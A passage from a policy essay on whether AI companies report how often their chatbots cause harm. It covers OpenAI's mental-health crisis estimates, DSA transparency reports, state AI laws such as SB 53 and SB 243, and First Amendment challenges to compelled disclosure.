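Large studies like these are the exception. *A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use* (Balayn, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2026) examines 111 documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the research institute AI2, including marketing material, guides and technical reports. Three of its five authors work at Microsoft. The paper sorts the information in each document by the question it addresses, such as who uses the AI and what for, and by whether it concerns actual use,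 potential use or use the company expected.

On average, 61% of the documents covered potential use and 51% covered actual use. The gap was much wider for how people interact with the AI and what they do with it, where 80% covered potential use and 39% covered actual use. In a typical example, Google announced that its NotebookLM tool was available in over 200 countries. That is the number of countries where people could use the tool, though a hurried reader may mistake it for the number where people do.

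Readers often can't judge the evidence in these documents. Balayn and colleagues found that 34% of the documents stated no method, though readers could sometimes infer one, and another 18% described their method ambiguously. Only 11 of the 111 documents reported large-scale analyses of logs. Some claims also went beyond the data. One Anthropic document estimated that start-ups accounted for 33% of conversations on Claude Code and large enterprises for 13%, although its data contained no information about the size of users' companies.

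The most important result for the 2023 proposal is that none of the documents reported on potentially harmful use by regular users who meant no harm, though several discussed how criminals might misuse AI. The review covered models up to GPT-4o and Claude 4, so newer documents may do better, and OpenAI has already done better on one subject.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. They come closer than anything else described here to what Narayanan and Kapoor asked for. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these figures:

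| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI's user figure for suicide covers only explicit signs, while its message figure also covers implicit ones. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applied the user shares to the more than 800 million weekly users at the time and calculated that about 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal planning and 1.2 million showed signs of unhealthy attachment. Some people are in more than one group, so the numbers can't be added together.

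OpenAI produced the estimates by writing detailed guides to what such conversations look like, consulting clinicians on the definitions and searching real traffic for matches. It warned that small changes in method can greatly alter the results because the conversations are rare. It also wrote that its detection system has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

A detector that wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 users would by itself produce a rate of 0.05%, most of the 0.07% that OpenAI reported for psychosis and mania. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the false-positive rate and recall that readers would need to correct the estimate, or a sample size or margin of error. The figures still show that ChatGPT regularly talks with very large numbers of people in distress, but they are too rough to support a comparison between 0.07% and, say, 0.05% a year later.

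A more basic limit is that the percentages describe the users' condition, and many of these people would have been in crisis without ChatGPT. The harm that OpenAI controls comes from bad replies to them, and it reported only how much less common those became. Replies that fell short of its standards fell by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania and suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates. If 10% of replies on suicide fell short before the update, 3.5% still did afterwards, but if only 1% did, the remainder was 0.35%.

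OpenAI published test scores, such as 91% compliance in more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. It deliberately chose conversations in which the model was likely to fail, and it cautioned that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

Outsiders could check very little of this. They can invent a crisis, describe it to ChatGPT and judge the reply, but they can't check the count of users. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with the work, and those who rated replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. So even with full access to the logs, outsiders couldn't settle how many replies were bad, though they could see how much the answer depends on who is judging.

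Platformer hoped for new data within six months or a year. Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature for alerting a trusted contact and new tests with simulated long conversations, but it contained no new estimates. It also reported that a California court was combining lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health. The litigation may make the company less eager to publish figures that plaintiffs could quote. OpenAI could clearly repeat the work, since it sampled its own traffic again in March 2026 for its study of predicting model behaviour before release, but so far these estimates come from a single measurement.

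### The missing error rates

Set against the four demands of 2023, the publications described above are uneven from one harm to the next:

| Harm | Definition and detection | Frequency | Enforcement | Safeguards in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse images | Published | Only what companies caught | Reports to NCMEC | No estimate of what they missed |
| Cybercrime and other deliberate misuse | Described case by case | None | Total bans, without reasons | Some failures described |
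| Mental health crises (OpenAI) | Outlined | Share of users and messages, once | No figures | Improvement in replies, without the level |
| Wrong medical, legal or financial answers | None for real use | None | Usually breaks no rule | Tests before release |

The last row is the emptiest, and it concerns very common uses. Microsoft reports that people ask more than 50 million health questions a day across its consumer products, including Bing and Copilot. Nearly one in five health conversations in Copilot involves people assessing their own symptoms. A 1% error rate across 50 million questions would produce 500,000 wrong answers a day. Some would be harmful, though many, such as a clinic's outdated opening hours, would not.

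Enforcement counts leave out a chatbot's own errors. If a chatbot overlooks a possible blood clot in someone who asks about calf pain after a long flight, no one is banned. Microsoft uses nearly the same example to explain why Copilot Health, its separate service for medical questions, asks follow-up questions. Before releasing the service in May 2026, Microsoft had more than 250 clinicians and members of the public evaluate its clarity, helpfulness and safety. Microsoft's account of the launch describes these tests but gives no error rate from them or from use since the release.

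Measuring how often answers are wrong would take modest effort. Suppose 5% of health answers are wrong. By the formula that Wei and colleagues use, a random sample of about 1,900 answers would be enough to estimate that rate to within a fifth of its true value. If 250 clinicians shared the work, each would review about eight answers. Having a second clinician review every answer would double the work, and estimating the rate of serious errors would require a larger sample. For legal and financial answers, a company could start with one country and one subject, such as tenancy or income tax.

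## Should governments require these reports, and can they?

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *Generative AI Companies Must Publish Transparency Reports* that if AI companies will not report on their own, "policymakers must require them to". They noted that the EU's draft AI Act had about a dozen transparency measures for foundation models, but none covered how people use the models.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since argued for compulsory transparency more broadly. Their 2024 paper with Bommasani offered its design principles to governments as well as companies. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists transparency requirements for high-stakes AI among the policies worth adopting however the technology develops. Their 2023 demand for harm rates is more specific, and no major law yet requires companies to report them.

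### Chatbot reports under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires some chatbot companies to publish transparency reports. Online services must report once a year on how they moderate content, or twice a year if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Companies used to file in incompatible formats, but data collected since July 2025 must follow a standard template, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*.

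The template has eleven tables, as the files in Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026) show. The tables cover government orders, complaints, action companies take on their own initiative, appeals, automated moderation, staff, and user numbers, but not prevalence.

OpenAI explains how to read its latest figures in OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. The report covers ChatGPT itself, its search function, the customised chatbots called GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. OpenAI received no orders from EU governments under the Act in 2025. Its other numbers follow some odd counting rules:

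- If OpenAI removes a post and closes the author's account, that counts as two actions.
- A warning to a user counts as a suspension of service.
- Complaints appear under whatever violation the complainant alleged, even if OpenAI found a different one or none.
- The median response time for a category is the median of its subcategories' medians, so a subcategory with one complaint weighs as much as one with 10,000.

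A reader who missed the second rule would take every warning for a user locked out of ChatGPT.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) differs in scope, covering only the features of Claude.ai that fall under the Act, from May to December 2025. It includes web addresses that an outside search provider blocked at Anthropic's direction. Anthropic says the template is "not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai". The two companies' totals aren't comparable despite the shared template, because Anthropic leaves out parts of its main chatbot while the other company includes its own.

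The Act also requires companies to indicate how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it errs. In its report for 2024, OpenAI said a new version of its moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal test. But it gave no error rate, so readers can't tell whether the model wrongly flags one harmless item in ten or one in 10,000.

Both companies therefore report enforcement, which leaves out most wrong medical answers.

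Social media companies have more experience with transparency reporting, but their first reports under the template still contained serious faults. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined eight platforms and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all of them. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Even with businesses and tourists counted as possible users, the figure was 1.65 times the number of possible users.

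The researchers could also check the reports against a public database in which platforms must record individual moderation decisions. They collected 630 million records and found that some platforms' reports conflicted with their database entries. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and its median delay was 30.9 days. A template alone didn't produce reliable data, but the database let outsiders find the errors.

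### What ChatGPT's designation adds

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service in the Digital Services Act's strictest tier. Its search function had 159.1 million users in the EU (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, pay for yearly independent audits and give researchers access to data. It faces fines of up to 6% of global revenue for breaches. Claude remains outside this tier because, according to Anthropic's support site, its EU user numbers were well below the 45 million threshold in the six months to October 2025.

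It is unsettled how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. The Commission called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* gives the example of an election, in which a request for the names of local candidates should fall under the Act but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, objects that emotional dependency and addictive design arise in the conversations that the strictest duties may not cover.

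OpenAI must assess risks from its search engine and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as one. This seems sensible, since people search and chat in the same window. The Commission has not yet tested the argument.

Even under a broad reading, the template wouldn't include prevalence. Designated companies do publish their risk assessments, which Bernard regards as rare public accounts of the harm platforms may cause (*Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, 2025). But a company can describe a risk without saying how often the harm occurs.

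Researcher access looks more promising. Approved researchers can request non-public data to study risks to public health, children or mental well-being. In principle, a team could ask for a random sample of conversations, or for counts that OpenAI made following the team's instructions, and estimate how common bad advice is. The privacy problem would remain, and companies may resist. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, the Commission has already found that X breached a simpler duty to give researchers effective access to public data.

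### Laws written for AI

The laws aimed specifically at AI mostly require descriptions of models, plans for avoiding disasters, and reports of individual incidents:

| Law | What companies publish | What they report to authorities | Regular public figures on harm in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Summary of training data | Serious incidents involving the most powerful models | None |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Critical safety incidents | None |
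| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework | Safety incidents | None |
| California's SB 243, on companion chatbots | Protocol for users at risk of suicide | Yearly number of crisis referrals, from July 2027 | The number of referrals |

SB 53 uses the name "transparency report" for a different kind of document, which a developer issues with a new model. It covers matters such as the model's intended uses and, for large developers, assessments of catastrophic risk. California will also publish an anonymised yearly summary of safety incidents. The law defines these narrowly, as events such as a loss of control that injures someone, so a chatbot's wrong advice about a lump would not normally appear.

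The EU's rules for general-purpose models have a similar emphasis. The Next Web reports that their guidance singles out weapons, loss of control, autonomous hacking and large-scale manipulation. Incident reports can reveal a new danger quickly, but they don't show what share of ordinary conversations goes wrong.

SB 243 comes closest to the 2023 proposal. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services, and the office will publish the data. This is still an enforcement count, so it can rise when a chatbot becomes safer. If 1,000 users express suicidal thoughts and better detection raises referrals from 300 to 900, the published figure triples. New York's law on AI companions requires a protocol for conversations about suicide but doesn't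 require operators to report a count.

Congress has considered a disclosure law but hasn't passed one. Democrats Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act in the House in December 2023. The bill would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to set standards for what developers disclose about training data, a model's limits and its performance in tests, including on subjects such as health and elections. It would not have required developers to report regularly on rates of harm from real use. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

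Republicans and Democrats are each divided over compulsory disclosure. Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley joined Democrats in 2025 to sponsor the TRAIN Act, which would help copyright holders learn whether developers had used their work. But in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to identify state AI laws whose disclosure rules might violate the First Amendment. Among Democrats, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's laws, while Governor Kathy Hochul of New York weakened the RAISE Act before signing it.

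Companies are divided too. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, while xAI told a court that enforcing a different California law, on training data, would "gut the AI industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). A company that supports rules on models and catastrophic risks may still object to having to publish how often its chatbot gives bad advice.

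### Can an American state compel the figures?

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and companies can invoke it. Whether a disclosure law survives depends largely on which test a court applies. Under strict scrutiny, a state must show that its law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Few laws pass this test. Courts are more lenient with commercial speech, which is roughly speech that informs a transaction, and more lenient still when a state requires companies to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product.

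California lost the most relevant case, which was over a 2022 law called AB 587. The law required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. They also had to report how they moderated such posts and how many they flagged. X Corp. argued that the state was forcing it to take positions on contested subjects and pressing it to remove lawful speech. California replied that it wanted factual disclosures to help consumers choose a platform.

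In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment. The judges reasoned that a company expresses an opinion on a controversial question when it says whether it treats a post as hate speech or disinformation, so they applied strict scrutiny. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the provisions.

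The blocked provisions included requirements to report statistics. A state therefore can't keep a reporting requirement from being blocked simply by asking for numbers, because someone must decide what "disinformation" is before counting it.

California has done better so far with AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025. Its case rests on three claims:

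- The law compels xAI to speak about how it builds its chatbot Grok, so strict scrutiny should apply.
- The disclosures would take its trade secrets without compensation.
- Terms such as "dataset" are too vague.

California calls the summaries factual product information that helps people compare AI systems. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge found that the law probably regulates commercial speech and applied an intermediate test, under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. xAI had described its trade secrets too abstractly, and it used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint. But Bernal also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, so his decision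 is weaker support for the state than the result suggests.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published the 2023 article, supports California. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should apply a relaxed test when a law promotes accurate information about commercial products and doesn't unduly burden the company's own speech. This test would greatly help a law requiring harm figures. It would also leave judges to decide when a description of a product becomes an opinion about speech.

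Courts would probably treat required harm figures differently depending on what they count. A law could require a company to state how many accounts it banned under its own rules, or how many reports it sent to NCMEC. The company would be reporting its own actions without adopting the state's view of anything. Rates of wrong medical answers involve more judgement, but they concern the quality of a product the company sells, whereas X's reports concerned what its users had written. Requiring a rate of political misinformation would raise almost the same objection as AB 587.

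A November 2026 decision on climate reporting complicates this distinction because the court treated two kinds of emissions figures differently. The Ninth Circuit allowed California to require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the state from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A chatbot's error rate is like a company's own emissions because it comes from the company's own service, but two doctors are more likely to disagree about whether an answer is wrong than two engineers are about how much fuel a boiler burned.

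Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk by letting each company use the categories in its own usage policy. But that would make the figures harder to compare and let companies choose flattering definitions. Narrow, factual categories, such as chatbots giving dangerously wrong drug doses, would help with both problems but leave out some of the most disputed harms.

### Costs, evasion and stronger rules

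Compulsory reporting would burden small companies more than large ones, because the sample needed depends mainly on how rare the harm is. To measure a harm that occurs in 0.3% of chats, a start-up with a million chats a quarter would have to label about 32,000 of them, nearly as many as OpenAI. At a minute per chat, that would take one person about three months.

A law can exempt small companies, as the Digital Services Act does for its transparency reports, or accept rougher figures from them. With only 2,000 chats, the range around the same 0.3% would be about 0.06% to 0.54%, which is too wide to detect a modest improvement but narrow enough to distinguish a rate of 0.3% from one of 3%. AB 2013 has no size threshold, so it applies equally to small developers. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a common report could lower costs for companies that face overlapping rules in several countries.

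Companies may also shape the figures to look good. If politicians and journalists treat a high enforcement count as proof of danger, a company's easiest response is to search less thoroughly for violations. Prevalence figures are harder to lower this way, but a company could still narrow its definition of harm or tell its reviewers to be lenient.

Audits can catch some of this if they take place and the public can read them. The Digital Services Act requires designated services to have an audit every year, but the consultancy KPMG found that two of these services, Temu and XNXX, had published no audit report by December 2025. An audit like Meta's also doesn't test the company's definition of harm. Researchers with access to the underlying data could relabel a sample under a different definition and show how much the rate changes.

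Some critics fear that governments will require reports instead of passing stronger rules, declare the problem addressed and leave users to protect themselves. This is a serious objection for chatbots, since someone in a crisis will not compare error rates before asking for help. The Next Web notes that regulators in several countries are already turning to rules on product design. Governments can adopt such rules before they have harm figures. For example, a state can order chatbots to show suicidal users a helpline number, but to learn whether the order helped, it would need to know how often chatbots failed such users before and after it took effect.
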